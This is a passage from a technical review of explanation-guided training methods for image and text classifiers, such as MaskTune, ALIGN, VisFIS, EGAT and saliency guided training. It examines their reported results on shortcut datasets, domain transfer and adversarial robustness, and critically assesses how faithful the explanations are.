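$C$ is the largest possible distance between two lists of probabilities, which is 2 when the distance is the sum of absolute differences. If the network gives two classes 0.9 and 0.1 and the linear model gives them 0.7 and 0.3, the differences add up to 0.4, so the score is $1 - 0.4/2 = 0.8$. Local fidelity is the average of this score over copies of the image with some squares hidden.

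Prescriptivity applies the score to one particular altered image. The program removes squares in order of their support for the predicted class according to $g$, strongest first, until $g$ predicts a different class. It then measures how closely the network's output on this image matches that of $g$. A high score means that the explanation correctly predicts how the network behaves once those squares are removed.

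Conciseness rewards explanations that rest on few squares:

$$\text{conciseness} = \frac{1}{F-1}\sum_{i=1}^{F}\big(1-|v_i|\big)$$

$F$ is the number of squares and $|v_i|$ is the importance of square $i$, scaled so that the maximum is 1. The score is 1 if one square has an importance of 1 and the others have 0, and it is 0 if all squares have an importance of 1. Robustness here is the average similarity between explanations from repeated runs on the same image, which differ for LIME because it samples at random. It does not measure resistance to altered or hostile inputs. A method with no randomness always scores 1.

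X-SHIELD scored significantly better than R-SHIELD on four of the five measures. Both methods were close to the maximum on local concordance and local fidelity, and Sevillano and colleagues consider the differences there minor. Their conciseness scores were also distributed similarly. The difference was clearest for robustness, where X-SHIELD scored better on every dataset. Its training should produce roughly this result, because it teaches the network to ignore low-ranked squares, which leaves LIME with fewer small effects to estimate.

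Random hiding (R-SHIELD) scored better than X-SHIELD on prescriptivity. Sevillano and colleagues reason that R-SHIELD trains the network on images with all kinds of squares hidden, including important ones, while X-SHIELD trains it only on images with unimportant squares hidden. The result is mixed, because X-SHIELD had the higher median on every dataset but also some extremely low scores, and the significance test, which compares the two methods image by image, favoured R-SHIELD. TranSpread nevertheless describes X-SHIELD's explanations as "significantly more robust and prescriptive", without mentioning that random hiding did better on prescriptivity.

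These tests treat each image as a separate piece of evidence. With thousands of images, even a tiny difference between two trained networks becomes statistically significant, but that does not show that the difference would reappear after retraining. The accuracy comparison had only 12 data points, so its result was uncertain.

Random hiding had already improved the explanations compared with ordinary training. In the earlier version of the method, robustness and conciseness each rose in 10 of 12 settings and prescriptivity in 7. LIME works by blanking out squares of an image, and an ordinary network hasn't been trained on such images, so some of this improvement may come from familiarity with them. R-SHIELD's network has also been trained on such images, so it is the right comparison for X-SHIELD's explanations as well as its accuracy.

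### Substitute masks in ALIGN

A researcher can also replace the mask with one from another source. Hong and colleagues did this for ALIGN, whose masker learns which regions to highlight. One substitute came from the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general-purpose outlining system. Another used each pixel's brightness as its mask value, so training pulled the classifier's heat map towards the bright parts of the picture. They also tested a version without mask guidance. The table gives accuracy in percent on the four VLCS datasets.

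| Mask guidance | VOC2007 | LabelMe | Caltech101 | SUN09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.61 | 80.31 | 99.95 | 81.76 |
| SAM | 85.51 | 77.66 | 99.80 | 79.70 |
| Brightness | 86.90 | 78.79 | 99.86 | 80.13 |
| Learned masks (ALIGN) | 86.91 | 80.23 | 99.98 | 82.54 |

Hong and colleagues write that both substitutes, SAM masks and brightness masks, improved on the version without guidance. In their results, however, accuracy fell on all four datasets with SAM masks, by 1.2 points on average, and on three with brightness masks. The claim holds better for sufficiency, which improved on all four datasets with SAM masks and on three with brightness masks. Comprehensiveness improved on two with SAM masks and on none with brightness masks.

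The lower accuracy supports Hong and colleagues' main argument that poor masks do harm. It also suggests that the content of the mask matters in ALIGN, since pulling the heat map towards an arbitrary target usually made the classifier worse. The exception is VOC2007, where the brightness masks, which have no particular connection with the task, matched the learned ones to within 0.01 points. The gain on that dataset is therefore poor evidence that the masker helps.

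Hong and colleagues also compared the masks without retraining anything. They blurred everything outside each mask and gave the images to five trained classifiers, all of which did better with the learned masks than with SAM's. The test somewhat favoured the learned masks, because the researchers had trained the masker to keep whatever lets a classifier recognise the correct class.

Neither substitute is a true random-mask control. Brightness depends on the image's content, and in some images it will pick out the object. A stricter test would give each image the learned mask of a different image. This would preserve the masks' typical size, smoothness and position, and remove only their connection with the image. On VLCS, the learned masks added an average of 0.5 points over no guidance, a gain small enough to need this test.

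### Random cues in place of human ones

The best-known result of this kind concerns masks from people. In visual question answering, a model gets an image and a question such as "What colour is the banana?" Models often learn to answer "yellow" from the question alone. The VQA-CP dataset exposes this by giving each type of question a different mix of answers in training and testing. The methods HINT and SCR train models to be more sensitive to the image regions that people marked or described as relevant. Both raised test accuracy by about 8 to 10 points.

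Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, replaced the human cues with useless ones. In one version they reversed the importance scores, so that training favoured the regions people had considered irrelevant. In two others they used random scores, either fixed throughout training or redrawn every epoch. The table gives test accuracy on VQA-CP in percent, averaged over five runs.

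| Cues | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary model) | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| Human | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Reversed | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random, redrawn every epoch | 48.1 | 49.2 |

Human cues worked no detectably better than useless ones, and models trained with either were right and wrong on the same questions about 90% of the time. Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the extra loss term works by disrupting what the model has learned about likely answers. Accuracy on the training data fell from 84.0% to between 69.6% and 75.9%, and the methods made models worse on a version of the dataset where the mix of answers is the same in training and test.

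They then got the same benefit without cues by adding a loss term that pushes the score of every answer, correct or not, towards zero. They applied this term to a fixed 1% of the training data, and test accuracy reached 48.9%.

Human cues did increase the share of correct answers that depended on a relevant region, compared with useless cues, but only to 30% for HINT and 20% for SCR. Without the random controls, a researcher would have seen explanations and accuracy improve together and could easily have credited the higher accuracy to the better explanations.

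One objection is that the human cues were too noisy to test the idea. *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) examined GQA, another dataset of questions about photographs, where programs often mark an object as relevant because it overlaps with the right location. This method marked 5.4 objects per question, compared with 2.6 when the program matched objects by meaning, so more than half of the "relevant" objects were irrelevant. If half of the real cues are noise, they have less of an advantage over random cues.

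Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, replied with a method that does depend on its masks. It adds four terms to the ordinary loss. These train the model to answer correctly from the marked regions alone, to be unsure when it sees only the unmarked ones, to have small gradients on unmarked regions, and to produce a saliency map that resembles the annotation. The table gives accuracy on test data whose mix of answers differs from that of the training data.

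| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.80 | 31.80 | 28.76 |
| Random regions hidden | 39.08 | 31.65 | 29.34 |
| VisFIS with annotated masks | 43.78 | 34.88 | 31.21 |
| VisFIS with random masks | 33.28 | 29.93 | 27.51 |

VisFIS also improved accuracy on test data with the original mix of answers, so its gains did not come only from making the model forget. Random masks reduced accuracy below that of ordinary training on all three datasets, which Ying and colleagues took as proof that the gains come from the annotations.

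That control puts random masks at a disadvantage, because training on them teaches the model things that are false. If a random mask leaves the banana unmarked, the loss trains the model to be unsure when shown the banana. Hiding random regions while keeping the correct answer is a more neutral comparison, and VisFIS beat that too. But on CLEVR-XAI, training on annotated regions alone, without the other three terms, raised accuracy by 4.1 points, and training on random regions raised it by 2.3, so more than half of that gain did not require annotation.

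Ying and colleagues also compared the plausibility of explanations with the correctness of answers across 4 million predictions. When an explanation was highly faithful, the answer was correct about 90% of the time if the explanation was also highly plausible, but only about 12.5% of the time if it was implausible. When explanations were unfaithful, accuracy hardly varied with plausibility. The researchers inferred that the training helps by making faithful explanations more plausible.

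The pattern makes sense, but it is a correlation, as Ying and colleagues acknowledge. Easy questions may produce both correct answers and sensible maps. The average plausibility of the maps also fell under VisFIS, from 28.8 to 22.7, while accuracy rose, which is hard to explain if plausibility drives the improvement. And the result doesn't apply to masks a model makes for itself, because plausibility here means agreement with an external annotation. A training loop without annotations might make the model's explanations more faithful, but it can't distinguish the 90% cases from the 12.5% ones.

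*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) later tested the same four terms and found that training on the marked regions alone gave the clearest gains in accuracy, while the two terms acting on the saliency map helped less. The images were pictures of clothing pasted onto photographic backgrounds with added shortcuts, and training used exact masks of the clothing. Training on the clothing alone raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average once the shortcuts stopped working. Terms that constrained the saliency map moved up to 14 points more of the map's total importance onto the clothing, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Training the model to be unsure when the clothing was hidden rarely helped, and combining all four terms did not reliably help. Dembinsky and colleagues chose the strength of each term by its accuracy on the same shifted test images,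 so even these gains are best cases.

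## Tests with planted shortcuts, unfamiliar data and adversarial attacks

A researcher who knows which shortcut the training images contain can measure how much a network relies on it by testing the network on images where the shortcut fails, which ordinary held-out data cannot show. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues tested MaskTune, their hide-most method, this way on digits, faces, birds and everyday objects, and it outperformed ordinary training each time. Results are more mixed when networks are tested on photographs from a new source. Gains in robustness to adversarial attacks come mostly from training on the attacks, not from the explanations.

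### Digits with a blue square

In the simplest test, a network sorts handwritten digits into two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. In training, 99% of the low digits and 1% of the high digits had a small blue square in the top left corner. One test set had no squares. The other had a square on every high digit and none on the low ones, so a network that relied on the square would misclassify almost every digit.

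As a random-mask control, Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues hid a randomly placed window of random size, up to half the image's width. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the spread across runs.

| Training | Squares reversed | No squares |
|---|---|---|
| Random windows hidden | 59.06 ± 9.25 | 91.02 ± 1.87 |
| MaskTune | 98.26 ± 0.27 | 98.46 ± 0.21 |

This is strong evidence that the explanation itself can help weaken a shortcut. The control did not match the area that MaskTune hides, but that is unlikely to explain a 39-point gap. Random windows fail here because they seldom cover one particular corner. A 14-by-14-pixel window has 225 possible positions on a 28-by-28 digit image, and only one includes the corner pixel.

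The task also suits MaskTune unusually well. The shortcut is a small square, separate from the digit and easy for a heat map to locate. MaskTune blackens the pixels it hides, and the background is also black, so covering the square leaves a normal-looking digit.

In the two-feature model, hide-most training increased the true cause's weight but left the shortcut's weight unchanged. Here accuracy differs by only 0.2 points between the two test sets, so the square lost nearly all its influence. A real network uses the same weights for many features, so training on masked images can probably weaken its response to whatever the masks hide.

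That would also explain why more than one epoch of masked training made the network lose useful features. The masked images lack the features that mattered most to the network, so nothing in the loss preserves its ability to use them. Training can therefore remove useful features, such as a cow's head, along with shortcuts, such as a blue square.

One round of masking is not enough when there are several shortcuts. On the digits with two misleading patches, accuracy reached 97.0% after the second round and 98.9% after the third. On digits without patches, accuracy was only 59.9% after the first round and 98.6% after the second, so the network had hardly learned to recognize digits until the masks covered both patches. When each round started again from the original images, accuracy on the digits with misleading patches was 24.9% after the third round.

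Nobody knows in advance how many shortcuts a real dataset contains. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues suggest repeating the masking until the network can no longer fit the training data. But training accuracy stays high as long as any predictive feature remains, genuine or not, so researchers can't use it to tell when all the shortcuts have been masked. To save time, Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues used a single round in their main experiments.

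### Worst-group accuracy on faces and birds

For photographs, researchers often divide test images into groups by label and by the attribute that might serve as a shortcut. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the task is to tell blond hair from dark hair, and the shortcut is gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs (0.85%) show blond men. If the test set had the same mix, a network that misclassified every blond man would lose less than one percentage point of average accuracy.

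The second dataset, Waterbirds, consists of birds pasted onto pictures of land or water. Most training images pair a bird with its usual habitat, so the hard groups are landbirds over water and waterbirds over land.

| Dataset | Training | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Ordinary | 47.2 | 95.6 |
| CelebA | MaskTune | 78.0 | 91.3 |
| Waterbirds, corrected | Ordinary | 80.8 | 94.0 |
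| Waterbirds, corrected | MaskTune | 86.4 | 93.0 |
| Waterbirds, corrected | Group DRO | 89.3 | 94.4 |

As worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose, the average error rate nearly doubled, from 4.4% to 8.7%. If blond men were the worst group both times and are as rare in the test set as in training, their improvement added only about 0.3 points to average accuracy, so accuracy for everyone else must have fallen by about 4.6 points.

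The baseline is also uncertain. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues credit the 47.2% to an earlier paper and do not report their own network's worst-group accuracy before masking, so some of the 31-point gain could come from other differences in training.

These comparisons depend heavily on how researchers choose each method's settings. JTT, which trains a model a second time with a focus on the images it first got wrong, reached 81.1% on the worst group when group labels were available for choosing the settings, but 40.6% without them. MaskTune reached 78.0% without using group labels at any stage, which is impressive because the next best method under that condition reached 55.0%. But Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues do not specify which images they used to compare MaskTune's own settings, which include the masking threshold.

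The MaskTune team trained the ordinary network itself on Waterbirds, which makes for a better comparison. It first corrected the dataset, in which some background pictures already contained birds and some landbirds were mislabelled because their species had names similar to those of waterbirds. Ordinary training then reached 80.8% on the worst group, against a published 60% before the correction. The gain from cleaning the data, together with any differences in training, was therefore nearly four times MaskTune's 5.6 points. Group DRO, which uses group labels to give the worst group more weight in training, scored 2.9 points higher than MaskTune, a difference within the spread between runs.

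### Objects on the wrong background

The Background Challenge is a set of test images that separates objects from their surroundings. It covers nine broad classes taken from ImageNet. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test images | Ordinary | MaskTune |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.3 | 95.6 |
| Object alone, background removed | 85.6 | 88.1 |
| Background from another image of the same class | 89.8 | 91.1 |
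| Background from a random image | 75.6 | 78.6 |

The last two rows suggest that MaskTune still relies a good deal on the background, contrary to what Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues conclude. Both rows use pasted backgrounds, so the main difference is whether the background fits the class. When it doesn't fit, ordinary training loses 14.2 points, MaskTune loses 12.5, and CIM, an earlier method also led by Asgari Taghanaki, loses only 8.7. MaskTune seems to have added some information about the object without removing much of the dependence on the background, much as the two-feature model predicts.

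They also ran MaskTune on the full ImageNet, which has no planted shortcut. Overall accuracy fell slightly, from 78.86% to 78.21%. Some classes improved greatly, with accuracy rising from 25% to 80% on "projectile, missile" and from 44% to 82% on "crane", so other classes must have lost at least as much in total. ImageNet also has a separate "missile" class with very similar pictures, so part of the gain on "projectile, missile" may have come from the model shifting predictions from one label to the other.

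In the last set of experiments, MaskTune could decline to answer, based on the product of the probabilities from before and after masking. On CIFAR-10, its error was 8.96% when it answered everything and 4.74% when it answered about 90% of the time. A single network that declined when its own confidence was low had errors of 9.58% and 6.52% at the same rates. The best competing method did about as well as MaskTune at the 90% rate, with an error of 4.67%. Combining two networks often reduces errors however they were trained, so a pair of ordinary networks would have been a useful control. The test images also contained no cases where a shortcut failed, so the experiment does not show whether MaskTune would decline to classify a cow on sand, as the theory behind it intended.

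### Photographs from a new source

Hong and colleagues ran transfer experiments without knowing which shortcuts the training data contained. They trained a network on each of the four VLCS collections and tested it on the other three, for 12 transfers in total. ALIGN, their method with a learned masker, beat ordinary training in eight transfers. Saliency guided training, the method of Ismail and colleagues, which hides the least salient features, beat it in seven.

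ALIGN's largest gain and largest drop in accuracy both occurred when networks were tested on Caltech101. Accuracy rose from 90.04% to 96.63% for networks trained on LabelMe, but fell from 73.37% to 65.77% for those trained on SUN09. With saliency guided training, the largest gain was from 56.36% to 59.58%, for networks trained on LabelMe and tested on SUN09. The largest drop was from 51.68% to 41.53%, for networks trained on Caltech101 and tested on VOC2007.

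Saliency guided training lost 5 to 10 points on all three transfers from Caltech101. Ordinary networks classify Caltech101's own test images with more than 99% accuracy, so a few easy features are probably enough to classify them. Hide-least training would likely concentrate the network on those features, which then fail on other collections. This fits the theory of entrenchment, but three transfers from one collection are weak support for it.

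Hong and colleagues repeated the experiment on Terra Incognita, a dataset of animal photographs, training on images from one location and testing on images from the others. For each benchmark, the table shows how many of the 12 transfers each method improved over ordinary training, and its average gain in percentage points. It includes two of the competing methods, SGDrop and DRE. SGDrop is a hide-most method that drops the highest-scoring features throughout training. DRE matched ALIGN without its masks in the earlier comparison.

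| Method | VLCS: wins | VLCS: average gain | Terra Incognita: wins | Terra Incognita: average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALIGN | 8 | +1.3 | 6 | +0.7 |
| DRE | 7 | −0.3 | 9 | +1.5 |
| Saliency guided training | 7 | −1.2 | 7 | +2.6 |
| SGDrop | 2 | −4.0 | 7 | +3.3 |

The methods rank in opposite order on VLCS and Terra Incognita. ALIGN's learned masks appear to help on VLCS and slightly hurt on Terra Incognita. ALIGN's small average gain over ordinary training on Terra Incognita also depends on one transfer, from Location 38 to Location 100, where accuracy rose from 18.75% to 43.01%. Without that transfer, ALIGN would average 1.5 points below ordinary training. Over all 24 transfers, ALIGN and saliency guided training each beat ordinary training in 14, with average gains of 1.0 and 0.7 points respectively.

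The results change again when measured by AUC, which reflects how well a model ranks images of a class above other images. ALIGN gained 5.7 points on average on Terra Incognita and lost 1.5 on VLCS. Because the results vary this much and no repeated runs were reported, these experiments do not show that any of the methods reliably improves performance on unfamiliar photographs.

### Better predictions without better maps

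Viviano and colleagues used chest X-rays to test whether saliency maps can show if a network will cope with new data. The masks came from people, and the outside knowledge in them gave the methods an advantage over any training loop that generates its own masks.

In one task, the network had to detect an enlarged heart in X-rays from two hospital collections. In training, 90% of the sick patients came from one collection, and in testing 90% came from the other. A circular mask marked the centre of each image as relevant, because networks had been picking up differences between the collections near the edges of the images. In the other task, the network had to detect pneumonia, and the shortcut was the direction of the X-ray, front to back or back to front. The masks were boxes marking the signs of disease.

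Viviano and colleagues measured performance by AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. They scored the maps by their overlap with the mask, which is the number of pixels in both divided by the number in either. The figures below are averages over ten runs, and the maps come from integrated gradients.

| Training | Collection shortcut: AUC | Overlap | Direction shortcut: AUC | Overlap |
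|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Everything outside the mask scrambled | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| Right for the right reasons | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

ActDiff trains the network to produce the same internal activations for an image and a copy scrambled outside the mask. GradMask and the method of Ross and colleagues in the last row both penalise gradients outside the mask.

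On the direction shortcut, ActDiff produced the best predictions but the worst maps. GradMask tied for the best maps, but its predictions were no better than guessing. On the collection shortcut, scrambling the background gave the best predictions but improved the maps only slightly. Someone who chose between these networks by their maps would often pick one that predicts less well.

A shortcut may not be confined to one part of the image, which would explain these results. X-rays taken from different directions differ throughout the image, including inside the box that marks the disease, so a mask cannot remove the difference.

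The masks could also hurt performance. When Viviano and colleagues removed the planted correlations, ordinary training reached an AUC of 0.93 on the heart task and 0.76 on pneumonia, while ActDiff reached 0.63 and 0.60. Methods that help when a shortcut stops working can therefore make a model worse when there was no shortcut, and a researcher without outside knowledge does not know which case applies.

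### What adversarial training does on its own

An adversarial attack changes an image very slightly in order to make a network misclassify it. The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), moves every pixel a small distance $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big)$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD), a stronger attack, takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time. Adversarial training defends a network by including attacked images in its training data.

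Adversarial training affects saliency maps even when the loss includes no explanation. In a linear model, the attack lowers the score of the correct class by $\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|$, so training against it works like a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights. The weights of features that only weakly predict the label tend to shrink towards zero, which makes the map sparser. But the attack's changes are much too small to erase a blue square or a hospital tag, so a network can resist attacks while still relying on such a shortcut.

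Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) measured these side effects in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*. They used the Gini index, which is 0 if every pixel has the same importance and approaches 1 if a few pixels have nearly all of it. Adversarial training raised the index of gradient maps from 0.49 to 0.68 on CIFAR-10, from 0.54 to 0.74 on pictures of clothing, and from 0.51 to 0.53 on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The maps also changed less when the researchers added random noise to the images.

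Maps from adversarially trained networks were less stable by another measure, changing more for a given change in the network's output on all three datasets. Accuracy on unperturbed images also dropped, from 90.9% to 80.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.3% to 70.8% on ImageNette.

People nevertheless preferred the new maps. Bhusal and colleagues asked 65 graduate students to rate how much they would trust a classification based on its map. The average rating rose from 2.02 out of 5 for ordinary networks to 3.08 for adversarially trained ones. A method that combines adversarial training with explanations can therefore produce sparser and more convincing maps even if its explanation term has no effect.

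### Adding an explanation term

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, combined the two in a method called EGAT. Many of the same researchers developed ALIGN. The loss is

$$L = \text{CE}\big(f(x),y\big) + 0.5\Big[D_{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x_{\text{adv}})\big) + 0.2\,\lVert\Phi(x)-\Phi(x_{\text{adv}})\rVert_2\Big] + \text{BCE}\big(\Phi(x), M(x)\big) + L_{\text{reg}}$$

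$\Phi$ is the network's Grad-CAM map. The bracketed part penalises changes in the predictions and maps under a PGD attack. The next term pulls the map towards a mask $M(x)$, and the last term, which ALIGN also uses, is for blended images. The mask is a greyscale copy of the photograph, so a bright sky gets a higher target than a black dog. ALIGN's experiments tested the same mask, and it usually lowered accuracy.

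EGAT resists attacks far better than the methods it was compared with, and its paper reports a 37% improvement in accuracy under attack. But the main comparison leaves out standard adversarial training. Chen and colleagues also ran an ablation, removing one part of the loss at a time, which gives a better idea of what each part does. The table shows percent accuracy under attack on the four Terra Incognita locations.

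| Training | Location 38 | Location 43 | Location 46 | Location 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.82 | 16.37 | 3.61 | 12.13 |
| EGAT without the adversarial terms | 36.22 | 18.89 | 4.35 | 26.64 |
| EGAT without the greyscale mask | 54.33 | 49.60 | 42.82 | 62.40 |
| Full EGAT | 54.52 | 48.34 | 42.40 | 55.27 |

Without the mask, accuracy under attack was equal or higher on six of the paper's eight datasets. The average was 58.1% without the mask and 56.5% with it, compared with 13.1% for ordinary training. Chen and colleagues accept that the version without the mask may be reasonable for users who do not need explanations. That version still keeps the Grad-CAM maps stable under attack, so the ablation does not completely isolate the effect of adversarial training.

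On photographs without attacks, the mask raised average accuracy at the four locations slightly, from 83.6% to 84.2%. Average accuracy was highest, at 86.1%, without the adversarial terms, compared with 84.4% for ordinary training.

EGAT also beat ordinary training in 11 of the 12 VLCS transfers, by 4.4 points on average. Chen and colleagues did not run the transfers without the mask, but they tested the effect of adding noise to it. In the transfers from Caltech101, heavy noise lowered accuracy by 1.3 points on LabelMe, 1.6 on SUN09 and 5.6 on VOC2007. Replacing the mask with one drawn by people raised accuracy by 2.0, 6.4 and 10.2 points, respectively. The mask's content therefore affects accuracy, and outside knowledge improves the mask. But EGAT still beat ordinary training on LabelMe and SUN09 with the noisy mask, so other parts of the method must account for much of the gain on those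 two datasets.

The transfer gains are harder to judge because the baselines differ between experiments. From Caltech101 to LabelMe, ordinary training reached 28.1% in these experiments and EGAT reached 38.2%. In the ALIGN experiments, ordinary training of a smaller network had reached 38.9% on the same transfer.

Chen and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument. For two images that share an object but differ by $\Delta$ in the background, they bound the change in the prediction:

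$$\lVert f(x')-f(x)\rVert \le \lVert\nabla_{\text{bg}} f(x)\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\rVert + \frac{\kappa}{2}\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$$

Here $\nabla_{\text{bg}}$ is the gradient with respect to the background pixels, and $\kappa$ limits how quickly the gradient can change. The bound is standard and holds for any sufficiently smooth network. The paper concludes that EGAT's predictions provably change less when the background changes, because the method makes both terms smaller, but the proof does not show that EGAT has this effect on the terms. EGAT penalises changes in the Grad-CAM map, not sensitivity to background pixels, and a greyscale copy does not mark which pixels are background.

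### LIME as a defence

In *Explainability-Guided Defense*, Wang, Nayyem and colleagues (2026) used LIME to look for features that a network should not rely on. Their method flags a feature if LIME scores it highly but a second, larger network does not support that score. It also flags features with large gradients and features whose LIME scores vary between slightly altered copies of an image. It then hides the flagged features, penalises their gradients and trains the network on FGSM attacks, repeating the cycle until the results settle.

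Accuracy under a PGD attack with $\epsilon = 0.01$ rose from 44.06% to 71.41% on CIFAR-10 and from 23.06% to 41.96% on CIFAR-100. The baseline lacked all three parts of the defence, and there was no version with adversarial training alone. Adversarial training can produce gains this large without LIME, so the experiment doesn't show how much the explanations added.

The second network is also an outside source of judgement, which avoids complete circularity only if that network doesn't rely on the same shortcuts as the first. A larger network trained on the same photographs could easily have learned them too.

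Wang and colleagues derive a minimum size for a successful attack, but their formula leaves out the gradients of the flagged features on the grounds that they are small, and small gradients can add up. If the method flagged 3,000 of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image and each flagged value had a gradient of 0.01, an attack with $\epsilon = 0.03$ could still change the score by 0.9.

Under an FGSM attack with $\epsilon = 0.01$, the defended network averaged 87.15% accuracy on photographs with added blur, noise or bad weather, but only 72.59% on uncorrupted photographs. This is puzzling because corruption should make images harder to classify. The two experiments probably used different models or settings.

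### Chest X-rays from another source

*Saliency Guided Adversarial Training for Learning Generalizable Features* describes a version of saliency guided training for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The method applies an FGSM attack to each masked image, then trains the network to give the same output for the attacked image as for the original. It sorts the gradients by signed value, on the reasoning that pixels with large negative gradients may show distracting objects that count against the correct class.

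The experiment varied the share of hidden pixels and included a version that hid none, leaving only adversarial training. The table gives the AUC on held-out scans from the training source and on scans from other sources.

| Training | Same source | New source |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Adversarial, no pixels hidden | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Adversarial, 5% hidden | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Adversarial, 10% hidden | 0.80 | 0.82 |
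| Adversarial, 15% hidden | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Adversarial, 20% hidden | 0.81 | 0.80 |

At the best masking rate, adversarial training accounts for 0.06 of the 0.07 gain on the new source. The other three masking rates did worse on that source than no masking. Masking pixels recovered most of the accuracy that adversarial training had lost on the original source, but the experiment had no random-mask control, so masking random pixels might have done the same.

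The new test set also has a shortcut. Its positive scans came from a public collection gathered from published figures and websites, while its negative scans came from healthy patients at a single American hospital. A network could therefore score well by recognising where a scan came from, without detecting the disease.

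## Do the explanations become more faithful?

Researchers also claim that training on explanations makes the explanations more faithful, and for some this is the main aim. Ismail and colleagues wanted better gradient maps without losing accuracy. Accuracy stayed within one percentage point of ordinary training on all six of their image and text datasets, and most of their faithfulness scores improved. The improvement is hard to interpret, however, because hide-least training teaches a network to do almost exactly what one of the scores measures.

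### Saliency guided training on text

Ismail and colleagues trained recurrent networks on three datasets from the ERASER benchmark: film reviews, FEVER (checking a claim against source texts) and e-SNLI (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). They highlighted the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words, then averaged the scores over these levels and five runs. Each cell gives the score after ordinary training, then after saliency guided training. SmoothGrad averages gradients over several noisy copies of the input.

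| Words chosen by | Reviews: comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Reviews: sufficiency (lower is better) | FEVER: comprehensiveness | FEVER: sufficiency | e-SNLI: comprehensiveness | e-SNLI: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.200 → 0.240 | 0.042 → 0.013 | 0.007 → 0.008 | 0.012 → 0.011 | 0.117 → 0.126 | 0.420 → 0.387 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.265 → 0.306 | 0.054 → 0.002 | 0.008 → 0.009 | 0.005 → 0.004 | 0.099 → 0.104 | 0.461 → 0.419 |
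| SmoothGrad | 0.198 → 0.256 | 0.034 → 0.008 | 0.007 → 0.008 | 0.006 → 0.006 | 0.117 → 0.118 | 0.476 → 0.455 |
| Random choice | 0.056 | 0.294 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.058 | 0.366 |

The gains on film reviews are large. Comprehensiveness rose by 15% to 29%, and sufficiency fell almost to zero. On FEVER, the scores changed by at most 0.001. The network's output there hardly changes whichever words are removed or kept, so the scores are of little use for judging any explanation.

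On both FEVER and e-SNLI, randomly chosen words scored better on sufficiency than the words picked by any saliency method, before and after the training. Ismail and colleagues suggest that the shortened texts may be the cause. An e-SNLI example has 16 words on average, so the three smallest highlights contain fewer than two words. At those sizes, the score mostly reflects how the network reacts to fragments.

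Ismail and colleagues report only one random score per dataset and do not say which network it came from. They needed one for each network, since training on masked text could improve the sufficiency of any set of words, including random ones. They also tried five ways of filling the gaps left by hidden words and kept the one that gave the best results on these three datasets, but they do not say how they measured "best". If they used the scores in the table, the gains are somewhat inflated.

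### The training target and the test

Suppose the highlighted features are the ones that the algorithm does not hide. Sufficiency is then the fall in the predicted class's probability between the full input $x$ and the masked input $\tilde x$, and the KL term in the loss limits that fall. By a standard result, Pinsker's inequality,

$$\big|p_c(x) - p_c(\tilde x)\big| \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,D_{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(\tilde x)\big)}$$

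for every class $c$. In the earlier example of the cat photograph, the probability of "cat" fell from 0.9 to 0.6 when the program hid the low-ranked pixels. Sufficiency was therefore 0.3, and the divergence of 0.23 allowed at most 0.34. If training reduces the divergence to 0.02, sufficiency cannot exceed 0.1.

The inequality holds for any choice of hidden features. Training a network to keep its output the same when randomly chosen features are hidden would also improve sufficiency for the random highlights. A low sufficiency score after hide-least training therefore mostly shows that the training lowered its loss.

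The test only partly overlaps with the training. On the reviews, the algorithm hid 60% of the words in training, while the test hid between 50% and 99%. In training, the algorithm also filled the gaps with copies of high-scoring words. The network therefore had to generalise somewhat beyond its training to score well on the smaller highlights.

Comprehensiveness is better evidence, because the loss doesn't reward a large change in output when the top-ranked words are removed. But it can also rise because the network depends more heavily on fewer features, whether or not they are the right ones, as happened in the two-feature model when the shortcut grew.

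There is a further problem with treating an unchanged output as proof of an explanation. Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022), in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, borrowed two terms from logic. A saliency method is complete if it can justify the labels the network gives, and sound if it cannot justify labels the network rejects. Let $f(x,a)$ be the network's probability for label $a$ on the full image, and let $g(x,a)$ be its average probability for $a$ when it sees only the top-ranked pixels for that label, over all possible numbers of pixels. Leaving out small cut-offs for very unlikely labels, the two scores are

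$$\text{completeness} = \min\left(\frac{g(x,a)}{f(x,a)},\,1\right), \qquad \text{soundness} = \min\left(\frac{f(x,a)}{g(x,a)},\,1\right)$$

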